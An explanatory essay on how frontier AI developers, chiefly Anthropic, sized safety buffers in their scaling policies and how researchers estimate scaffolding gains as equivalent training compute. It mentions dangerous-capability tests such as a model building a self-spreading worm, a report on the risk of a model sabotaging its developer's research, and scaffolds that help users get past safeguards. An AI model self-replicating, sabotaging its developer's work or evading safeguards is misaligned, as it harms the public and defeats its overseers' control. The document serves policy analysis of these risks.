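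The rule is a weak guard against later scaffolds. It sets the attacker's assumed budget at 1% of the developer's training cost, so testers of a model that cost $2 million need only assume $20,000 of improvement, which a criminal group could easily exceed. Anthropic also limited the techniques to the best "we are aware of at the time". The rule therefore helps with the elicitation gap but doesn't cover scaffolds that users invent afterwards, which may cost almost nothing to build. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic recognised a small risk that a stolen level-3 model could survive and spread after new post-training improvements, whose size it found hard to estimate.

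Anthropic's buffer was meant to cover progress between test rounds. The company in effect set an alert threshold, with tests that triggered slightly below the level of ability that worried it. It would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

If a test found a model just short of the trigger, Anthropic could train it to almost four times the effective compute before the next test was due. The dangerous level lay six times above the trigger, so just before that next test a factor of only about 1.5 would remain (6 divided by 4). That margin would have to cover the training that went on during the tests and any gains from better scaffolds. A finished model tested at its final size and found just under the trigger would go on sale with the full factor of six. Whether 1.5 or 6 is enough for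 scaffolds depends on how much training compute a better scaffold is worth, and Anthropic offered no estimate.

Anthropic promised to run tests every three months, whether or not it had trained a larger model, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tooling, including scaffolds. It also wrote that models at higher levels might need tests after every doubling of effective compute, or "a more conservative safety buffer" to allow for the pace of post-training and elicitation techniques. This linked the size of the buffer to later enhancement, but only as a future possibility.

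Anthropic also had to translate six times the compute into a pass mark on a test. For the risk that a model might copy itself, it listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as building a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected people could easily improve on a 10% success rate. To provide the buffer, Anthropic set the warning threshold at passing half the tasks.

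The alarm was sensitive enough that a model with only a 10% success rate could often set it off. Such a model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at a task, so it would pass three or more of five such tasks, and trigger the alarm, about 77% of the time. But Anthropic published no calculation connecting the threshold of half the tasks to a factor of six in compute. The buffer may have been a factor of two or a factor of twenty, and the rules alone don't show which.

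This mattered because Anthropic's response depended on the size of the buffer. If a test triggered a warning and the necessary safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training and study the risk. If it then found that the test had left a buffer of more than a factor of six, and that the model was not close to dangerous, it could write new tests and resume training. If it learned that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop taking new customers and check how existing ones used the model. It expected the buffer to make withdrawing a model rarely necessary.

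### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic replaced this policy in October 2024. In a review of the first year, posted on the web page that lists the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the five sample tasks without updating the policy. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, which it did not name, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

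Anthropic said its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. It also thought the risk from its missing elicitation was low. But the two lapses make each other worse, because a rough estimate of the buffer gives little assurance that it will cover a gap in elicitation.

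Version 2.0 removed both the 1% figure and the factor of six. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained that specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". The company still described such predictions as an aspiration. In place of the numbers, it promised to match the effort it expected from adversaries and to estimate informally how further training and research would change a model's results.

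The first of these promises fixes a fault in the 1% rule, since an intelligence agency's budget doesn't depend on how much the model it wants to misuse cost to train. The second gives outsiders less to check, because an informal estimate can be poor without breaking any promise. Outsiders couldn't verify the factor of six either, but they could ask Anthropic whether it had met it, and asking led to the admission about the unnamed domain.

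Version 2.0 also doubled the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic had found that three-month rounds pushed its teams to test often instead of well. The longer interval gives scaffolds more time to improve between tests. At the worked example's fast rate of one doubling every four months, they would add 0.75 doublings in three months (a factor of 1.7) and 1.5 doublings in six (a factor of 2.8). Better tests could justify the longer interval, because they narrow the elicitation gap. But in the same update, Anthropic stopped stating how much improvement its buffer would cover.

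### Expected and surprising enhancements

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic first asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' accumulation of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. A footnote gave better prompting and agent scaffolding as examples of these methods. Anthropic ran a full round of tests on any model that qualified, ideally within about a month. These rules lasted until February 2026, with changes mainly to the thresholds and security standards.

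This trigger could also apply to existing models, so a model already on sale could need full testing because scaffolds had improved. Anthropic counted the improvement in months because it had no way to measure the effect of better scaffolds more precisely. Months are a crude unit, since six months in which toolmakers find a much better way for agents to keep notes count the same as six months in which they find nothing.

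In a full round, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It therefore had to leave room for the improvements it expected, but not for surprising ones. The hobbyists' September scaffold from the earlier example could count as either, depending on what the developer had expected in March. Anthropic used "widely accessible" to mean techniques that a group with moderate resources could use without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. This excludes an expensive scaffold built by a state, and most of what Goemans and colleagues call asset gain.

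Anthropic said that it included a buffer, which it called "headroom", in case someone modified the model through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or stole it in the months after testing, and so created a model that reached a threshold. It added that these effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research. These cases do not include customers who build a scaffold around a model they reach through the ordinary interface, although their scaffolds count as post-training enhancements and there are far more such customers than thieves.

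Version 2.2 also required testers to estimate informally how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next full round of testing began. This is the closest any version of the policy came to a buffer sized for scaffolding improvements, because it covered gains in elicitation up to the next round. But Anthropic called the estimates open research questions, and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them for judgments about risk.

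Two other rules in version 2.2 compensated for the missing number. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and move to the stronger safeguards. Like a buffer, this second rule made the developer bear the consequences of uncertainty.

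Anthropic used an alert threshold for AI research, though it did not call it one. The lower of its two capability thresholds in this area was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out as long as a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Models soon passed this checkpoint, and by Cotra's estimate the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was already well beyond it. In February 2026 Anthropic still found that Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgments than it would like. Rather than rely on those judgments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

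A buffer is measured from a threshold, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set none for hacking. Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate further, and said that neither the threshold nor the right safeguards were clear yet. It promised to test for this ability either before or after release. The developer in our earlier example, with a hacking model and a pass mark of 40 tasks, could not have taken that mark from this policy.

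### Risk Reports instead of a distance

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, mainly because of concerns about competition between developers rather than about measurement. The earlier versions committed Anthropic to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other companies did. The company now argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

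In the new policy, Anthropic also declined to say in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Under the policy, a developer should instead make "a strong argument" that its safeguards contain the risk. Outside the changelog, version 3.4, in force from July 8, 2026, doesn't mention safety buffers or scaffolds and sets no test interval in effective compute.

The main replacement is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company sells publicly and some it uses only internally. It describes the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk from each danger, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal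 model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

New models trigger all of these extra analyses. If someone publishes a much better scaffold for a model already on sale, version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to assess it until the next Risk Report. Since July 2026, a report need only describe the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic takes the full six months between reports, a scaffold that appears just after that date might not be assessed for seven months. At the fast rate, scaffolds would add 1.75 doublings in that time, a factor of about 3.4. Even then, Anthropic need not repeat the old tests with the new scaffold, though it must describe the evidence it used.

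The reports have the advantage over a buffer of covering safeguards as well as abilities. Anthropic no longer claims that its strongest models cannot help with known biological weapons. It relies on classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), vetting of the customers it exempts from them, and security against theft. For those models, a better scaffold matters mainly if it helps people get past the safeguards. Buffers matter more for the company's smaller models, which it sells with lighter protections because it believes they are less able to do harm.

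Version 3.4 has one threshold that takes forecasts into account. It concerns AI systems that automate research, and Anthropic considers it met if, among other conditions, the company observes "or expects" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Anthropic also said it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for this danger, with lighter requirements. Those would be alert thresholds, but Version 3.4 does not commit the company to them.

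### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind used the term "safety buffer" in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, with early-warning tests that would flag a model before it reached a critical level of ability. The company did not say how large the buffer was. By the reasoning behind Anthropic's figures, the buffer would have had to exceed a factor of six, since a model's effective compute could rise by that much between tests.

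In the second version of its safety policy, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind described an alert threshold and said it might test more often or move the threshold if the pace of progress made the buffer inadequate. It also committed to equipping models with suitable scaffolding during tests, so that the results would reflect the systems people were likely to build with them. This approach requires testers to anticipate future scaffolding, and the company can adjust it when scaffolds improve faster than expected. However, outsiders cannot tell how much of the buffer remains or when the company should move the threshold.

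The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set a shorter interval, calling for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In the revised framework of April 2025, OpenAI said tests should use the best scaffolds available at the time. That is a demanding standard for elicitation, but a developer can meet it and still leave no safety margin for better scaffolds built the following year.

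### How far below the threshold

A policy can require a model to be "sufficiently far" below a threshold without defining how far that is. Anthropic's published documents about its models give some distances. The most exact are in its first *Risk Report*, published in February 2026.

In one trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed scheme. The internet-only group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for requiring its stronger protections, called ASL-3, was 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%.

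Opus 4 therefore fell 7 points short, but its score had a margin of error of 13 points either way. Anthropic treated the model as though it had crossed the threshold, which is one of the two responses METR's protocol allows in that position. The company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger protections, and has since required them for every model of similar or greater general ability. It acted before the measured score reached the mark because the remaining gap was too small to rely on.

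Sonnet 4 kept the lighter protections. Its users' average score was 28 points below the threshold, with a margin of error of 11 points. A better scaffold would have to raise that average by about two-thirds to reach the threshold, which leaves a good deal of room even for someone who expects large gains from scaffolding.

The buffer is much smaller on another test. Anthropic also gives its models long virology tasks to carry out as agents, with a threshold of 0.8. Claude Haiku 4.5, which also has the lighter protections, scored 0.76 on one of them in the best of five attempts, 0.04 below the threshold. Because the task is long, this seems a likely place for a scaffold to close the gap. Crossing the threshold on one test alone would not move Haiku 4.5 into the category with stronger protections, because Anthropic compares a model's general ability with that of Opus 4 and looks at several tests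 together.

Anthropic did not adjust any of these scores for later scaffolds. It gave three reasons why the results are hard to translate into real danger: it knows little about the attackers' skills, experts disagree about how much practical know-how an attacker needs beyond written instructions, and testers must use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Better tools released after the tests would be a fourth reason, especially for a model that stays on sale for years.

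Anthropic allowed for later scaffolds when it assessed automated research, but it used opinions instead of measurements. By early 2026, its models did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the scores could no longer show how far the models were from the capability threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. This counts as a buffer because it specifies a period and a kind of improvement.

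METR found serious weaknesses in the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. When Anthropic contacted them, four said the chance was below half, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had pressured them, but noted that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the results towards reassurance. It also doubted that staff can judge the upper limit of what elicitation could get out of a model they have barely used. It recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

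Another problem is that the survey question covered only the next three months, while Anthropic had given itself up to six months between Risk Reports. If "modest" improvements in scaffolding are those made in one quarter, the survey doesn't cover the second quarter.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Those months are also indirect evidence about scaffolds, since thousands of customers had been free to build better ones, but they are weaker evidence about people who would keep a success secret. METR had reviewed some unpublished material under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the review. METR wants to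 limit that power to redactions in future.

Later documents describe the distance to a threshold in words. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic placed the model "well below" its human engineers at AI research. It judged the model to be under the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader can't calculate how much of a margin described as "well below" would remain after scaffolding improvements, or tell whether the description already allows for them.

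Anthropic had the same difficulty in its second Risk Report, in August 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that the company concluded its models had not yet doubled the pace of AI progress, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability no longer separated strong models from stronger ones. In 2024 Anthropic had accepted a rough buffer because abilities improved smoothly with scale. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale.

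Tests that depend on people have not saturated in the same way, but they are slow to repeat. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts who design new biological or chemical weapons, and an outside review by MCNAIR noted that this finding depended on tests that need a great deal of human work. To learn how a new scaffold had changed what an old model could do, a developer would have to assemble the graders and participants again or trust the automated tests.

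In November 2026, Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Like a developer with a buffer, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed before any one model had clearly crossed it, but it was allowing for its next models, not for what customers might build around the present ones.

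Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even where its policy did not require it. The pause applies to new models, so customers can still build scaffolds around those already on sale.

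## Estimating scaffolding gains as extra training compute

To check whether a buffer stated in effective compute, such as Anthropic's sixfold buffer, covers the scaffolds that customers will build, a developer needs to convert scaffolding gains into equivalent training compute. The usual measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to do as well without an enhancement as it does with it.

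Suppose our developer has trained three versions of its hacking model that differ only in training compute. The smallest solves 22 of the 70 short tasks, the version with twice the compute solves 26, and the version with four times the compute solves 30. With the scaffold the hobbyists publish, the smallest version also solves 30. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is therefore 4, which is enough on its own to use up a buffer of four times effective compute. A sixfold buffer would have a factor of 1.5 left.

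The figure depends on both the scaffold and how the model responds to training. If each doubling of compute had added only one task, the same eight-task improvement would have taken eight doublings, and the gain would be 256-fold.

### The survey of 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to compare fourteen enhancements that researchers had published since 2020. GPT-4 was then a leading model, and developers have since built several of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into their models. The survey sorted enhancements into five kinds, and the table gives one example of each.

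| Kind | What it does | Example and its gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | teaches a model to use software such as a search engine | Toolformer: over 20 on facts, maths and dates, about 1 on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | changes the text put to the model | chain of thought (reasoning step by step): over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
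| Scaffolding | structures the model's reasoning and passes information between copies of it | LATS: over 10 on short programming problems | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | produces many answers and picks one | a verifier that rates 100 answers: over 26 on school maths | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | supplies better examples for fine-tuning | InstructGPT: over 130 on some language tests, none on many | about 0.3% | unchanged |

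In principle, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute C, add the enhancement and measure again, estimate the compute C′ that a plain model would need for the higher score, and divide C′ by C. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and other people's papers seldom contained enough data to estimate C′, so they usually looked for a larger plain model that the smaller, enhanced one had beaten. For example, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, when it used LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions and learns from failed ones. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, which makes the gain greater than 10.

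Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that a score rises by the same amount each time training compute grows tenfold. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, a simpler scaffold. If GPT-4 used ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10 to the power 39/15, or about 400. Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain because it relies on only two models to relate scores to compute. If GPT-4 had led by 20 points instead of 15, the same 39-point gain would have been equivalent to about 90 times the compute.

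Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the survey, put the typical range at 5 to 30. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The survey used an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, so those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000, excluding labour.

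Scaffolds were the weakest part of the survey. Davidson and colleagues could estimate a gain for LATS but lacked the data to do so for two other scaffolds, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel. Many agents of the time also did things that a bare model could not, such as playing Minecraft or running chemistry equipment. If a bare model scores zero at every size, the scaffold's gain can't be compared with the gain from a larger model. The measure therefore works worst for the scaffolds that add the most capability. Even so, Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should treat a measured capability as a lower bound and consider a safety buffer. They thought a developer could use a smaller buffer if it monitored how people used the model and stopped risky enhancements.

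### From single gains to a running total

A developer can't tell from a list of gains how long its buffer will last. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn the list into a yearly rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written as background for risk assessments by the organisation SaferAI. They described the work as full of guesses and published it to get comments before running experiments.

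Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how well a model released in one year would perform with the enhancements of later years. An inability claim depends on this later performance. The usual measure of AI progress instead compares each year's new models using that year's new methods. They had published and stolen weights in mind, since these stay in use while enhancements accumulate. They counted a technique as an enhancement if it cost no more than 10% as much as the original training and raised the cost of running the model by no more than a hundredfold.

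For each of the five kinds of technique, they kept a running total of the gain. New techniques often overlap with old ones, so multiplying all the gains together would overstate the total. They gave each new technique a "composability" exponent, usually between 0 and 1, and raised the smaller of the two numbers (the old total or the new gain) to that power before multiplying. With an exponent of 1 the techniques stack fully, and with 0 the smaller one adds nothing. They also reduced each gain to reflect an "average task".

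| Date | Scaffold | How it works | Gain on HumanEval / HotpotQA | Gain assumed for the average task | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | CodeT | the model writes tests for its own code and keeps the best solution | 4 / – | 2 | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| October 2022 | ReAct | the model alternates between reasoning and acting | 2 / 4 | 2 | 2^0.7 × 2 | 3 |
| December 2022 | Parsel | the model splits a program into functions and searches for versions that work together | 7 / – | 4 | 3 × 2 | 6 |
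| March 2023 | Reflexion | the model reflects on its failures and tries again | 5 / 86 | 5 | 6 × 5^0.1 | 7 |
| October 2023 | LATS | the model searches a tree of actions, with reflection and memory | 20 / 400 | 20 | 7^0.4 × 20 | 44 |

Parsel includes CodeT, so they multiplied by 4/2 instead of choosing an exponent. LATS accounts for most of the total. If they had given LATS the same exponent as Reflexion, the total would have been 24 instead of 44.

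The exponents were chosen with little evidence. LATS was expected to make ReAct redundant, but on HotpotQA the two together gave a gain equivalent to about 1,800 times the training compute, compared with 400 times for LATS alone and 4 times for ReAct alone. That is slightly more than the 1,600 times expected if the gains stacked fully. However, the result comes from one dataset, and few known papers showed the joint effect of several enhancements.

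The individual gains are uncertain too. Lifland and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating HumanEval scores to training compute. LATS raised GPT-4's score to 94.4%, but four papers had reported scores of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87% for plain GPT-4. Using their average of 79% as the baseline, the curve makes LATS equivalent to about 19 times the training compute. The gain falls to 6 times with a baseline of 87% and rises to 66 times with a baseline of 67%. It also depends on the base model. LATS raised GPT-3.5 from 48.1% to 86.9%, which is equivalent to about 49 times the compute on the same curve.

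### Combining the five kinds

To get one number for all enhancements, Lifland and colleagues sorted the five running totals from largest to smallest. They kept the largest as it was, raised the next to the power 0.6, the next to 0.6² = 0.36, and so on. The combined gain can then never fall below the largest single total, and each further kind adds less. By October 2023 the totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools:

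169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 169 × 21 × 3.9 × 2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 45,000

That is about 4.7 *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten). Taken literally, this means that by late 2023, a model from before May 2020, when the series starts, would perform on the average task like a model trained with 45,000 times as much compute.

Their own document gives a reason to doubt this. To illustrate diminishing returns, they wrote that no enhancement could realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the gain on that task must be below four orders of magnitude of training compute. Their total for the average task is 4.7 orders, which is more than four times as much compute as that ceiling. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because competitive programming is only one task. But most of the gains were measured on GPT-3 and later models, and some of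 the techniques help small models little. Nobody had shown that the gains would add up to 4.7 orders on a model as weak as GPT-2.

Applying the rule to the dates in their table gives the rise over time.

| Date | Prompting | Solution choice | Tools | Data | Scaffolding | Combined gain, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 26 | – | – | – | – | 1.4 |
| October 2021 | 26 | 20 | – | – | – | 2.2 |
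| March 2022 | 45 | 32 | 9 | 30 | – | 3.3 |
| July 2022 | 45 | 32 | 9 | 134 | 2 | 3.9 |
| March 2023 | 45 | 32 | 16 | 134 | 7 | 4.0 |
| October 2023 | 45 | 161 | 16 | 169 | 44 | 4.7 |

Lifland and colleagues fitted a straight line to their chart and got a slope of 1 order of magnitude (tenfold) a year. The end points of the table give a similar rate, 3.2 orders in 3.4 years. But the combined gain grew unevenly, rising by 1.7 orders in the nine months to July 2022 and by only 0.75 in the next fifteen months.

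Part of the jump in July 2022 looks like a mistake. The data total rises from 30 to 134, although the only technique listed for that month has an exponent of 0 and should have added nothing. Without that rise, the series would end at 4.3 and grow more steadily, at a little over 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

The power of 0.6 was a guess, and they called it arbitrary. They also tried other values they considered defensible. The slope fell to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year with a power of 0.3 and to 0.8 with 0.45, and rose to 1.6 with 0.8. They asked readers not to take the central figure too seriously.

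The scaffolding entries alone give a gain of 44 times, but removing them lowers the combined gain only from 4.7 orders of magnitude to 4.4, a factor of 1.8. That factor is 1.05 with a constant of 0.3 and 5.2 with a constant of 0.8. By this method, for a model that already had every other enhancement, fifteen months of scaffold building added between almost nothing and more than a fourfold buffer could cover. Lifland and colleagues found too few experiments on how well scaffolds stack with other enhancements to say which end of that range is closer.

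### Converting a yearly rate into the life of a buffer

If enhancements add r orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, a B-fold buffer lasts log₁₀(B)/r years. At 1 order of magnitude a year, a fourfold buffer lasts 0.6 years, or about 7 months. The next table uses the central, lowest and highest slopes from Lifland and colleagues.

Anthropic's own estimate implies slower growth. In a footnote to its policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements. It called the 3 an "informal estimate" and gave no reasoning for it.

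| Size of the buffer | At 3 times a year (Anthropic) | At 0.6 orders, or 4 times, a year | At 1 order, or 10 times, a year | At 1.6 orders, or 40 times, a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4 months | 3.5 months | 2.1 months | 1.3 months |
| 4 times | 15 months | 12 months | 7 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 times | 20 months | 16 months | 9 months | 6 months |

The top row shows the margin left under Anthropic's 2023 rules when a model's effective compute had grown almost fourfold since its last test. At the central rate, enhancements would use up that margin in about two months, but Anthropic had promised tests only every three months. A model that stopped just short of the trigger and went on sale with the full sixfold buffer would have been covered for about nine months. Anthropic's later rule, which called for a full round of tests after six months of new enhancements, looks reasonable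 by the same arithmetic. Six months at the central rate adds a factor of 3.2, close to the fourfold rise in effective compute that was the rule's other trigger.

The formula assumes a smooth rate, but enhancements arrive in steps. The scaffolding total stayed at 7 from March 2023 until LATS raised it to 44 in a single month. A developer that tested in September and relied on the average rate would have greatly underestimated that jump. Over longer periods, the formula probably overestimates gains. Lifland and colleagues expected diminishing returns on any one model, which would make a large buffer last longer than the table suggests.

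It is also hard to picture what a factor of four means in ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute moves a model up by about one standard deviation among human professionals. Its author calls this rough conversion speculative. It rests partly on exams, where GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. At that rate, a fourfold buffer covers a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a profession to about the 73rd percentile. For our developer, that might be the difference between a typical security analyst and a good one.

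### Four problems with the measure

Lifland and colleagues came to think that the compute-equivalent gain had serious flaws. One is that the gain grows when training helps less. If extra compute barely raises the score on a test, any enhancement seems enormous, and if larger models do worse, the gain is infinite. Davidson and colleagues had already run into this problem in their 2023 survey. Google researchers had fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned science and maths papers and had it vote among many answers. Under the straight-line assumption, the combined gain from these two techniques was about 1.2 million on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 6 on a set of easier word problems. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures were implausibly high.

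Another weakness is that nobody has defined the "average task". Lifland and colleagues grouped tests into clusters, such as maths, coding and question answering, and treated five as the most important. If a technique helped with only one cluster, they counted a fifth of its gain. They estimated that WebGPT, which let a model browse the web, had a gain of 20 on question answering, then multiplied by two-fifths to get 8. That average doesn't help a developer making an inability claim about hacking. Reflexion's gain was 5 on programming problems and 86 on multi-step questions, and an attack on a network might resemble either. Lifland and colleagues recommended analysing tests from the domain of concern instead.

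Selective publication also inflates the figures, because researchers tend to report the tests where their method does best. In the paper that introduced chain of thought, the gain on many tests was equivalent to more than 9 times the training compute. A later study, on models trained with a better balance of model size and data, implied a gain of about 1.5 times on several tasks. Lifland and colleagues settled on an estimate of 3 times.

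Newer enhancements use more computation each time the model runs. LATS multiplies it by about 160 (its creators confirmed 168) and the verifier by 200, so both exceed the researchers' own hundredfold limit. Some of the rise over time therefore comes from extra computation rather than better ideas. The researchers thought this biased their estimated rate upwards, but that the many enhancements they had missed would roughly cancel out the bias.

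Their HumanEval data suggest that scaffolding gains depend on more than the amount of computation used. GPT-4 solved about 79% of the problems in one attempt, and 84.1% when it had 128 attempts and any success counted. With Reflexion it solved 91%, using about 30 times the computation of a single attempt. The figures come from different papers, but they suggest that Reflexion used extra computation much more effectively than repeated attempts did.

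A recent example is less clear. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of games. At the "high" reasoning setting, the model scored 27.6% with a plain scaffold and 53.2% with one built for the benchmark, which used nearly seven times as many tokens. At the "xhigh" setting, the plain scaffold scored 50.5% with less than twice as many tokens as it used at "high". A user could therefore get most of the specialised scaffold's gain by changing a setting, so the whole gain shouldn't be credited to the scaffold. The specialised scaffold still helped at "xhigh", where it scored 71.1% with four times as many tokens as the plain one.

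How much running costs matter depends on the attacker. Davidson and colleagues noted that they matter little when someone needs to demonstrate an ability only once. A group that needs one successful break-in can pay 160 times as much for it, but a group that wants to attack thousands of small firms may not be able to afford that.

### Revisions since 2025

Reasoning models prompted researchers to use the measure again. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Ho and Berg fitted a curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's models and read the estimates off it. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute. Across benchmarks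 and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value near 10.

They then separated the effects of training and longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, and they assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally. This matters for a buffer because the developer does the training before release, but a customer can often buy more thinking afterwards. They also warned that a large gain can correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text to train on.

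Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported the kind of controlled experiment called for in the 2023 and 2024 papers. His team added published improvements to a small version of GPT-2 and measured how much compute each saved. Three of them together gave a gain of about 3.5. But all three changed the model's design or training, so the result doesn't measure the gain from scaffolding. He left out methods that work when the model runs, and called Epoch AI's earlier estimates for them "potentially dated".

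A more basic difficulty is that a scaffold's gain may depend on the size of the model. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI cited a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer's gain was 6.3 at one training scale and 26 at a scale thirty times larger. If scaffolds behave similarly, a gain measured on one model can't be carried over to a model of a different size. A buffer of four times effective compute would then cover different amounts of scaffolding on our developer's small model and on its large one.

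Ho's best guess was that software makes new models about 10 times more efficient to train each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got 60 with one averaging method. Both figures describe how much less compute a developer needs each year to train a *new* model to a given level. An existing model gains nothing from training methods developed later, so neither figure can replace the rate from Lifland and colleagues, even though Ho's central value happens to equal it. Ho listed the rate of post-training progress as an open problem because companies publish too little about the compute they spend on post-training.

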